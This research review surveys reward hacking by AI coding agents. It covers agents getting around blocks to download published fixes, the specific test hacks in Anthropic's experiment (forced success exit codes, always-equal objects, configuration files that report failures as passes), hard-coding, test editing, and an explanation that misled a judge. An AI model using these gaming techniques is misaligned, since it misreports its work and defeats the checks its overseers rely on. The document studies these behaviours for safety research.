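In these tasks, an agent fixes a bug in a copy of a public software project. The actual fix is on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Before training, the team removed the copy's links to the online original and any later versions stored with it. This standard precaution stopped working in the later stages of training, when agents reconnected the copy to GitHub, downloaded the project again or fetched its history with general download tools. The team believed nobody had reported this before.

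The agents needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a link to the project and a network word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". When a command was blocked, the agent was told that the action was prohibited. After inspecting attempts by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the cheating. Agents trained with the rule also learned to work for longer, and their average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130.

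Rogero cites this comparison as some evidence that training reinforces successful cheating, and it is probably the best such evidence from the training of a real product. The tests themselves were sound, though, and the flaw was that the agent could get a finished fix without working it out.

It is harder to say what the agents trained with the block had learned. The block prevented both the behaviour and the reward for it, and warned the agent each time. An agent that would copy a repair if it could would therefore look honest while the block was in place. To find out whether it would, the team would have to remove the block after training and give the agent new tasks, which the comparison did not include.

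Developers at the Chinese company Xiaomi tried something similar with Qwen3-32B, an older model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that the official software packages for SWE-bench still contained the real repairs, which nobody had properly deleted. The developers trained the model in packages with this flaw and counted commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's whole history. The model tended to earn its reward by looking at the repairs. The count is only a rough measure of cheating, because programmers also read a project's history for legitimate reasons.

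*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's developers later saw the tendency in early experiments with their own model. They now delete everything in the history that comes after the bug, but this doesn't remove public discussions of it. In one of their examples, an agent repairing the web framework Django read the change history of the public bug report to learn how the bug had been fixed.

### Anthropic's experiment with known hacks

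In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They made sure a model knew how to cheat, trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating, and examined how it behaved elsewhere.

The model could learn about the hacks either from its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, or from earlier training on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble ordinary text. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reuses this design and describes three hacks from it. An agent could end the test process with a success code, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

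Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments that it uses to train its products. The model learned to hack, and Rogero reports that other bad behaviours also became drastically more common, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

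*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove the bad behaviour with ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on conversations. The training removed the behaviour from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable on this task, then leave that statement out when they test the model. The model can still hack during training and get the reward, but this technique reduced misalignment elsewhere by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

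MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its early training on human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. If it is then rewarded for cheating, it becomes more like a character who cheats and might also lie or sabotage. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is only following instructions, so the association has less effect. Rogero cautions that researchers still don't understand well why such prompts work.

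This result is hard to explain with the older theory alone, in which Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to the formula that scores the agent. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement in the prompt greatly changed what the model learned from hacking, although the formula still rewarded it. The faulty reward can explain why hacking spread during training, but it does not by itself determine how the model behaves afterwards.

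#### Knowledge and reward together

Anthropic had told its model about the hacks, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed. Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, provide some evidence on this from four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models trained for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming contest tasks, with a grader that all three hacks could fool. A stricter grader ran each function directly and compared its output with the right answer, but did not affect the reward. A program counted as reward hacking only if it contained one of the three hacks, passed the first grader and failed the stricter one.

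All four models learned to hack after reading the synthetic documents, even though their training prompts did not mention hacking. When the prompts described the hacks but prohibited them, the models still hacked, though they started later and did it less. Few honest attempts passed on these tasks, so nearly all the reward went to attempts that cheated. This is an extreme version of the earlier calculation about stored answers.

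Hu and colleagues also trained some models on the documents alone and others with reinforcement learning alone. They gave these models' programs to other agents as examples, and almost none of those agents picked up a hack. When the examples came from a model trained both ways, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in up to 85% of its attempts. These results measure how hacks spread to other agents, not how often the models that wrote the examples hacked, but they suggest that neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

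### Where inoculation fails

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by fine-tuning models on examples of bad behaviour. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest ones to everything else. When they then used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

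A prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also bring the behaviour back. GPT-4.1 can learn to claim to be Hitler from 90 harmless-looking answers that match his biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models made the claim in at most 1% of their answers, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. They made it almost every time with the inoculation prompt, and at substantial rates with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

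*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found the same kind of leak from prompts that negate the inoculation prompt or share its keywords. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that how closely a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity resembles the inoculation prompt's is a better guide to which prompts cause it than wording alone.

For a coding agent, the worry is that a customer who writes "do not hack the tests" might bring back the behaviour that the training prompt had kept contained. None of these experiments shows this in a released model. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and they suggest that Anthropic's method may be safer because its model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before acting. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the original prompt 3.1% of the time when its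 training examples included reasoning and 6.3% when they did not. They also think that models associate evil less strongly with hacking a test than with posing as a Nazi.

The permission seems to work only if it is in the prompt when the model makes its attempt. Anthropic also added the permission to the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them. That model was still misaligned, especially when acting as an agent.

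### Cheating without a faulty reward

A few experiments have produced cheating without rewarding it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites one, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which a model learned to hard-code answers to incorrect tests even though the training labels judged every outcome correctly. Such labels assess only the result, and a correct program can come with reasoning that focuses on what the tests will accept. A model could learn that way of thinking from examples whose results were all honest.

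In another experiment that the essay cites, training on documents about reward hacking was enough to make a model cheat on tasks. Hu and colleagues found only a weak effect from documents alone, which seems to conflict with this result. However, their models went through ordinary instruction training after training on the documents, which may have weakened any effect, and the two experiments measured different things. The first result matters because new models train on public writing, and public writing about reward hacking has grown quickly since 2024.

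A model can also pick up a habit from an older model. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. As Rogero retells OpenAI's explanation, a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on answers from the resulting models, so the new ones could acquire the habit by imitation. Special-casing could presumably spread the same way, in which case the newer model's own rewards might look sound.

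Rogero also points out that a model can learn a shortcut without reinforcement learning. One model, trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. This is weak evidence against the older theory, because the shortcut still scored well on the training measure.

The strongest alternative to the faulty-reward explanation is the conjecture that models cheat because sound training taught them to persist. The essay calls this speculation, but it fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing, which typically came after repeated honest attempts had failed.

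If persistence is the cause, giving the model an acceptable way to stop should reduce cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this in the three coding settings by telling models what to do if they could not complete a task. In the setting with the empty file, cheating fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. It fell less on the contest problems. Average cheating across the three settings dropped sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the rest.

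The drop gives some support to the conjecture, at least for some companies' models. But a way out also shows that the user will accept an unfinished task, which might restrain a model however it learned to cheat. Directly telling models not to record invalid sales nearly eliminated that form of cheating, while telling them not to hard-code test cases made only a modest difference. Training that rewarded cheating in code but not in sales could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the settings.

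### Whether models seek reward as such

If a faulty reward did teach a model to cheat, the model might have learned only a habit, such as skipping any test that fails. It might instead have learned to work out whatever the grader rewards and do that. Alex Turner thinks almost none of the cheating observed so far shows models pursuing reward for its own sake.

Both kinds of model would edit the same test, so seeing a model cheat does not show which kind it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI devised a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

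1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other swapped these preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents have to describe the grader and someone else as wanting different things. In early trials with only one authority, models that read about its preference often concluded that everyone else shared it, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please anyone, not necessarily that authority.

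Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then has to break the promise to finish its coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
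|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For differences in coding style they used a scale that allows for rates near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. The gap on this scale is

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

where p is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, and q is the rate when they swap. Applied to the broken promises, the formula gives about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

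The style experiments used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that only the authorities' preferences could affect the result. They used 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

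Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

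This still doesn't show that the flawed tests caused the increase, because the comparison was with the original models, not with copies trained for equally long on tests they could not edit. The grader's influence also grew during o3's ordinary training, so any reinforcement learning might have produced some of the increase.

Whether these results contradict Turner depends partly on definitions. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about a grader guide its behaviour. The model need not value reward for its own sake, and the grader can be an evaluation or a monitor. The late o3 checkpoint meets this definition on the promise task. Overwriting its own reward would be the clearest case of what Turner calls reward optimisation, but the experiment does not show that the checkpoint would do this if it could.

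The results count against the idea that o3 learned only fixed habits, because a habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to hack and those that were not, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

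The o3 checkpoints came from a single run without safety training, so they are not the model that customers used. The tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to convince it.

If an agent has only learned to edit test files, its developer can protect the files and train the habit away. If it has learned to adjust its behaviour to the grader, better tests may make it behave well in training without changing what it does when it detects no grader.

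### An experiment that would separate the explanations

For a deployed model, the most useful experiment would start from a checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning. The developer would train one copy on the original tasks and tests, and a second for just as long on the same tasks with every known loophole closed. A third copy would get no further training. The developer would then test all three on new tasks with loopholes that had not appeared in training. The cheats should be easy enough for all three copies to carry out, so that a lack of skill isn't mistaken for honesty.

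| Main cause of the cheating | Original tests | Repaired tests | No further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewards | Cheats often | Cheats rarely | Cheats rarely |
| Persistence learned from sound training | Cheats often | Cheats often | Cheats rarely |
| Earlier documents or imitation | Cheats often | Cheats often | Cheats often |

The result would probably be a mixture, and the differences between the copies would show roughly how much each cause contributes. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on all three copies would also show whether flawed tests make a model more sensitive to its grader than reinforcement learning alone does.

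Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model because they don't have the earlier checkpoint, the training tasks or the graders. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they could not tell how much cheating came from rewarded exploits and how much from a general style of reasoning, because they lacked access to the training environments and the models' attempts in them. Højmark and colleagues could study o3 only because OpenAI took part and fine-tuned the checkpoints. An open-weight release includes the finished model and sometimes an earlier version. With both, outsiders can compare the model before and after training, but they can't repeat the training with better tests.

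A laboratory has all of these things, but it would still have trouble with the second copy, the one with repaired tests. If that copy also cheated, the laboratory would have to check the copy's training attempts for missed loopholes before attributing the cheating to persistence. The Qwen Team's agents, for example, found new routes to the published repairs after the team had closed the known ones.

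## How system cards and benchmarks measure reward hacking

A passing test result looks the same whether a model solved the task honestly or cheated. To measure how often models cheat, laboratories and benchmark designers set tasks that have no honest solution, leave shortcuts open and record which models take them, or hold back a second set of tests. What counts as reward hacking in each study depends on the method used. Published rates range from 0% to about 80%, even among recent Claude models.

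### Anthropic's cards

In two of the Claude 4 system card's measures, a classifier or a human reviewer has to decide whether a program is a hack. One measure uses the training environments, and the other uses hard coding problems on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to cheat. The card also uses impossible tasks, where any program that passes must be a hack.

Testing later models on problems chosen because Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on them makes those models look somewhat less prone to cheating than they are. Claude Sonnet 3.7 probably cheated on some of those problems by chance, and nobody searched for the problems on which Claude Opus 4 was most likely to cheat. Impossible tasks can avoid this bias, but they show only what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly.

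Anthropic ran the impossible tasks with and without an instruction against hard-coding. Comparing the two runs shows how much a model still cheats when told not to. A correction in September 2025 changed the instruction's apparent effect on Claude Opus 4 from a 90% reduction in hacking to a 63% reduction.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two pages of an unofficial online guide to the card, *Section 4a* and *Reward hacking*, list reward hacking rates on impossible coding problems for two 2026 models.

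| Model | No instruction | Told not to hack | Share of hacking removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (corrected) | 51% | 19% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |

The hacking rate without the instruction falls from each row to the next. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked about twice as often as Claude Opus 4, and Mythos Preview hacked at roughly the same rate as Claude Opus 4. The guide also covers impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. On these tasks, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

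Comparisons across the cards are unreliable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 did not disclose how the company built or scored its impossible tasks, so the 2025 and 2026 tasks may differ. The 2026 coding rates are also all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with as few as 40 attempts per condition. With 40 attempts, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 without the instruction would be three attempts.

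Anthropic has also changed where it puts reward hacking in its system cards. The Claude 4 card gave it its own section, while the abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 card lists it as part of the alignment assessment, along with sabotage capability and evaluation awareness (whether a model notices it is being tested). AI safety theorists would have classed it as an alignment problem from the start, although Anthropic's staff had built the 2025 tests largely from Claude Sonnet 3.7's transcripts.

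Hack rates on coding problems don't cover some of the behavior that now worries Anthropic. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Tests that use impossible coding problems cannot detect incidents of that kind. Anthropic kept the "low" estimate in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

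OpenAI's two 2024 system cards reported no rate of reward hacking, only the incident of the broken container. Readers cannot compare an incident with a rate, and laboratories that do publish rates may measure them on different tasks. Benchmarks that give every model the same tasks are therefore a safer way to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, published a method for creating impossible tasks. They start from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and have Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. On the digit-sum task, a one-off change would make the test for 305 expect 9 instead of 8. A conflicting change would keep the correct test and add a second test for 305 that expects 9.

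An agent can pass the one-off version by adding a special case for 305. No ordinary function can pass the conflicting version, because it would have to return two different results for the same input, so the agent must edit the tests or find a more unusual workaround. When a test in one task required a single value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often the tests called it and changed its answer on the second call.

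The designers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on both the real repair and the untouched code, and discarded any task whose tests either version passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks. They added 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench without this check, because LiveCodeBench supplies no standard solutions. Agents could read and change the tests and submit up to ten times. The designers instructed them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong.

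GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49%. The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, in over 79% of their cheats on those tasks, whereas GPT-5 and o3 also often used special cases, altered comparisons and programs that remember earlier calls.

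These rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On contest problems whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so part of the cheating might reflect a guess about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt left out the request to pass the tests.

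Letting models hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. A model's measured cheating rate therefore depends on the prompt and permissions used in the test.

The rule that every pass is a cheat has an exception. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, which left agents unable to exploit them, almost no agent passed. Most of those that did seem to have written unusually accommodating programs that happened to satisfy the altered test.

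*ImpossibleBench* can also test the methods others use to detect cheating, because its designers know which programs cheated. Models acting as judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django's database code prefer new option names to outdated ones. Its code still preferred an outdated name, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted the model's explanation that this was for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented the explanation to justify the cheat or had misunderstood the task.

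The paper introducing the benchmark cites Amodei's 2016 paper for the meaning of reward hacking, and an aircraft-landing simulation from the 1990s as an early example. Two reports of behaviour in 2025 prompted the benchmark, METR's report on o3 and a developer's complaint that a coding assistant had "just casually deleted my test file". Its technique of altering tests comes from software engineering.

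### When an honest solution exists

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench that can be solved without cheating. In the first version, from November 2025, each agent has ten minutes and a folder that contains the problem, a solution file, the testing script and most of the tests. The agent can change any of these files. The benchmark secretly withholds 30% of the tests, up to a maximum of ten. It flags a program if the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one, if the agent altered the test files, or if a judging model classifies the program as a hack. A person then reviews the flagged cases.

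The agents rarely cheated on the 145 clearly stated problems. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, never hard-coded answers, but it changed the test files before testing in 0.7% of the problems.

Claude Code also submitted what the designers call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of these problems. One of them computed the correct answer for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, on the assumption that most large cases probably came to 0. Gabor and colleagues class such programs as misaligned but not as reward hacking, since they might be a best effort at a hard problem. Counting them would have raised Claude Code's reward hacking rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

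The other nine problems are faulty. In one, the agent must find any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for an input of 1 the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. The designers think the right response to such a problem is debatable, and they report these results separately.

Their review also shows that hidden tests alone are weak evidence of reward hacking. Six of Claude Code's programs on the clear problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Only one of these was a hack, while three were heuristic solutions and two were honest attempts that had missed something. The comparison with hidden tests also missed Claude Code's other two hacks, because they had failed the visible tests too. Judging models did much better, unlike on SWE-bench, perhaps because a contest solution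 is short enough to read in full.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses longer tasks, such as cleaning records and training a model on them, or tracing a fault through a server's logs. The tasks have honest solutions, but the agent can also cheat by finding the grader's files or forging the output of a step it skipped. The benchmark detects cheating by applying fixed rules to a complete log of the agent's commands.

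In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers in two steps. Its output was correct, so comparing visible and hidden test scores would not have detected the shortcut. This counts as cheating under the rules because the agent read a file that was not part of the task.

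Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the rules on 47. In the other three, the agent had listed a folder without using anything in it. Overall cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.6% and o3 at 11.8%. On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, all 13 models cheated at least as often. The rate rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Opus 4.5, and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

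The smallest rates warrant some caution. The paper describes ten six-step instances of each task family. One exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, yet several models have rates below 1% for a single family. The gap between the Claude models and o3 is too large for this discrepancy to matter much, but differences between rates of 0.6% and 0.9% are not a reliable basis for ranking models.

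Thaman starts from Krakovna's 2020 definition of specification gaming and uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that target the reward or the means of measurement. The loopholes copy ordinary evaluations, in which the agent can often read the test files and grading scripts.

Other designers deliberately plant shortcuts so that they can detect reward hacking by checking whether an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has 89 command-line environments, each with a planted shortcut. Amodei and colleagues suggested nearly the same technique in 2016 and called it trip wires, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* takes its method from recent experiments in game-like settings.

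*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, for example by putting near-copies of the test data in the training data. Its reward hacking rates are far higher than Thaman's, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, with five of the seven agents above 50%. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Some of these cases may be carelessness, since analysts also use leaked data by mistake.

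*CheatBench* (2026) covers mathematical research, office work and visual tasks as well as code. It calls the behaviour "reward gaming", a term used in one of the titles of Skalse's 2022 paper, and gives ten categories equal weight in the overall score. One category is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Two agents could therefore get the same overall score even if one only flatters users and the other only hard-codes its answers.

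### Hidden tests and unfinished programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. They take this measure directly from theory, citing Skalse's 2022 definition of reward hacking, with the visible tests as the proxy and the hidden tests as the true reward. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

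The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group results. A hidden test would require both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a complete program should pass all the tests.

Every agent learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with task size. For tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

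Deliberate exploits were rare. A typical database program had separate code for each feature and no way to pass information between them. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues say that an agent that writes such a program is not deliberately hacking. When they showed agents tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points.

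The measure is also less strict than Skalse's definition, which requires a change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A gap for a single program shows only that the proxy overstates its quality. One *SpecBench* run met the stricter condition. Before the agent produced its 2,900-line lookup table, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

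### Looking for an answer that is not there

METR's Rust task, in which o3 searched for answers that did not exist, was an isolated case in 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) is devoted to such searches. Nine models each made three attempts at each of 20 hard repairs to Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui cut off the network, removed all later versions from the project history and let the agents read files but not change them. Because there were no answers to find, the study could count only attempts to find them.

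Gui sorts the attempts by how far they stray from an engineer's normal work. The mildest is asking for later versions of the project. A more serious one is searching the raw storage of git, the version-control program, for deleted versions. The worst is searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried all three after reasoning that benchmarks often copy a project and return it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be present.

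The results list the search patterns that each model showed on each task but give no overall rate. On the last ten tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine, while Kimi K2.7 only queried the installed software on one, a build system repair for which Gui considers such queries ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing beyond such queries on any of the 20 tasks.

Some of the boundaries are a little arbitrary. A model counts as cheating if it tries to download the published fix, but not if it remembers the same fix from its training and reproduces it. Many programmers would look at the latest version of a project before fixing an old copy. Doing so counts as cheating here because the evaluator wants to see whether the agent can manage alone, and nothing in the task described for these agents makes this as clear as a rule against looking would.

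*Coding or Cheating?* defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task, citing only sources from 2025 and 2026 for the definition. No attempt could earn a reward in the sealed environment, so strictly speaking, nothing the study counts fits its own definition. It measures a habit that would earn reward in other environments. Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but these runs can't establish it.

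Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reported very different results for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Rogero, Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, and that model judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution. Gui had concluded from the nearly clean record that recent Claude models no longer have this problem.

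Both results could be right. A model might readily use an answer that is easy to find, yet not search the whole machine for one that is missing. The tests also differed in their tasks, supporting software and perhaps model settings. But Gui's conclusion goes too far, because a test with no answers to find cannot show what a model does when answers are available.

According to Rogero, METR found in a report on February and March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The model used various elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often the model succeeded.

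### Whether stronger models cheat more

The benchmarks disagree on this, and much of the disagreement comes from what they count.

| Study | What it counts | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tests | More cheating, except in newer Claude models |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coded answers and altered tests | Less cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models |
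| Thaman | Shortcuts recorded in the log | No consistent pattern |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Smaller gaps |
| Gui | Searches for the answer | No ranking |

An agent passes an impossible test only if it tries to cheat and the cheat works, so its measured cheating rate is the share of tasks on which it tries multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose a weak model tries on 80% of tasks and succeeds in 40% of those, while a strong model tries on 50% and succeeds in 90%. The weak model's cheating rate would be 32% and the strong model's 45%, even though the strong model tried less often. Thaman therefore describes *ImpossibleBench* as measuring the capability to fabricate a pass.

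*SpecBench*, by contrast, makes less skilled models look more prone to reward hacking. It measures the gap between a model's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Since every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests it fails. If two models each pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 80% of the hidden tests and the other passes 50%, their gaps are 18 and 48 points, even if both tried honestly to do the task.

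Task difficulty also affects cheating differently in the two designs. On Thaman's tasks, agents cheated more on harder versions, as expected if they take shortcuts when honest work gets long. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on SWE-bench, where agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task if the original was easier. Their explanation is that an agent has to understand a project to cheat in it. Because no agent can solve the impossible version honestly, an easier original task mainly makes cheating easier.

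A benchmark with fixed tasks can show a decline in reward hacking even when models are just as prone to it, because stronger models can solve more of the tasks without cheating. Gabor and colleagues accept that the falling rates for Anthropic's models may mean only that the models now cheat on harder problems instead.

Capability is probably the wrong variable for explaining how often models cheat. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 did so in 11.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share their architecture and early training, but their cheating rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. These differences suggest that cheating depends on how a company trains its models after the early stage, as did the before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.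 The exceptions to the trend also group by company. They are the newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* and, as Rogero notes, the GPT models in Cursor's report.

Rogero's separate claim that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways has better support. A model that can barely program could not write an object that compares equal to every string. But sophisticated hacks are weak evidence of frequent hacking, and a reader who has just seen an ingenious hack may easily overestimate how common such hacks are.

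### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who measure ordinary ability must also decide how to count cheating. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it dropped them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

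Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It passes three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Drop | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. In the example, the horizon is shorter than the length of these tasks if cheating counts as failure, equal to it if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and longer if cheating counts as success. The success rate usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in that rate can change the horizon a lot.

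None of these treatments measures how well the model solves tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as failures underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks properly. Dropping them overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it removes tasks the model would have failed. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Which error is largest depends on what the model would have done without the loophole, which can't be determined from the runs.

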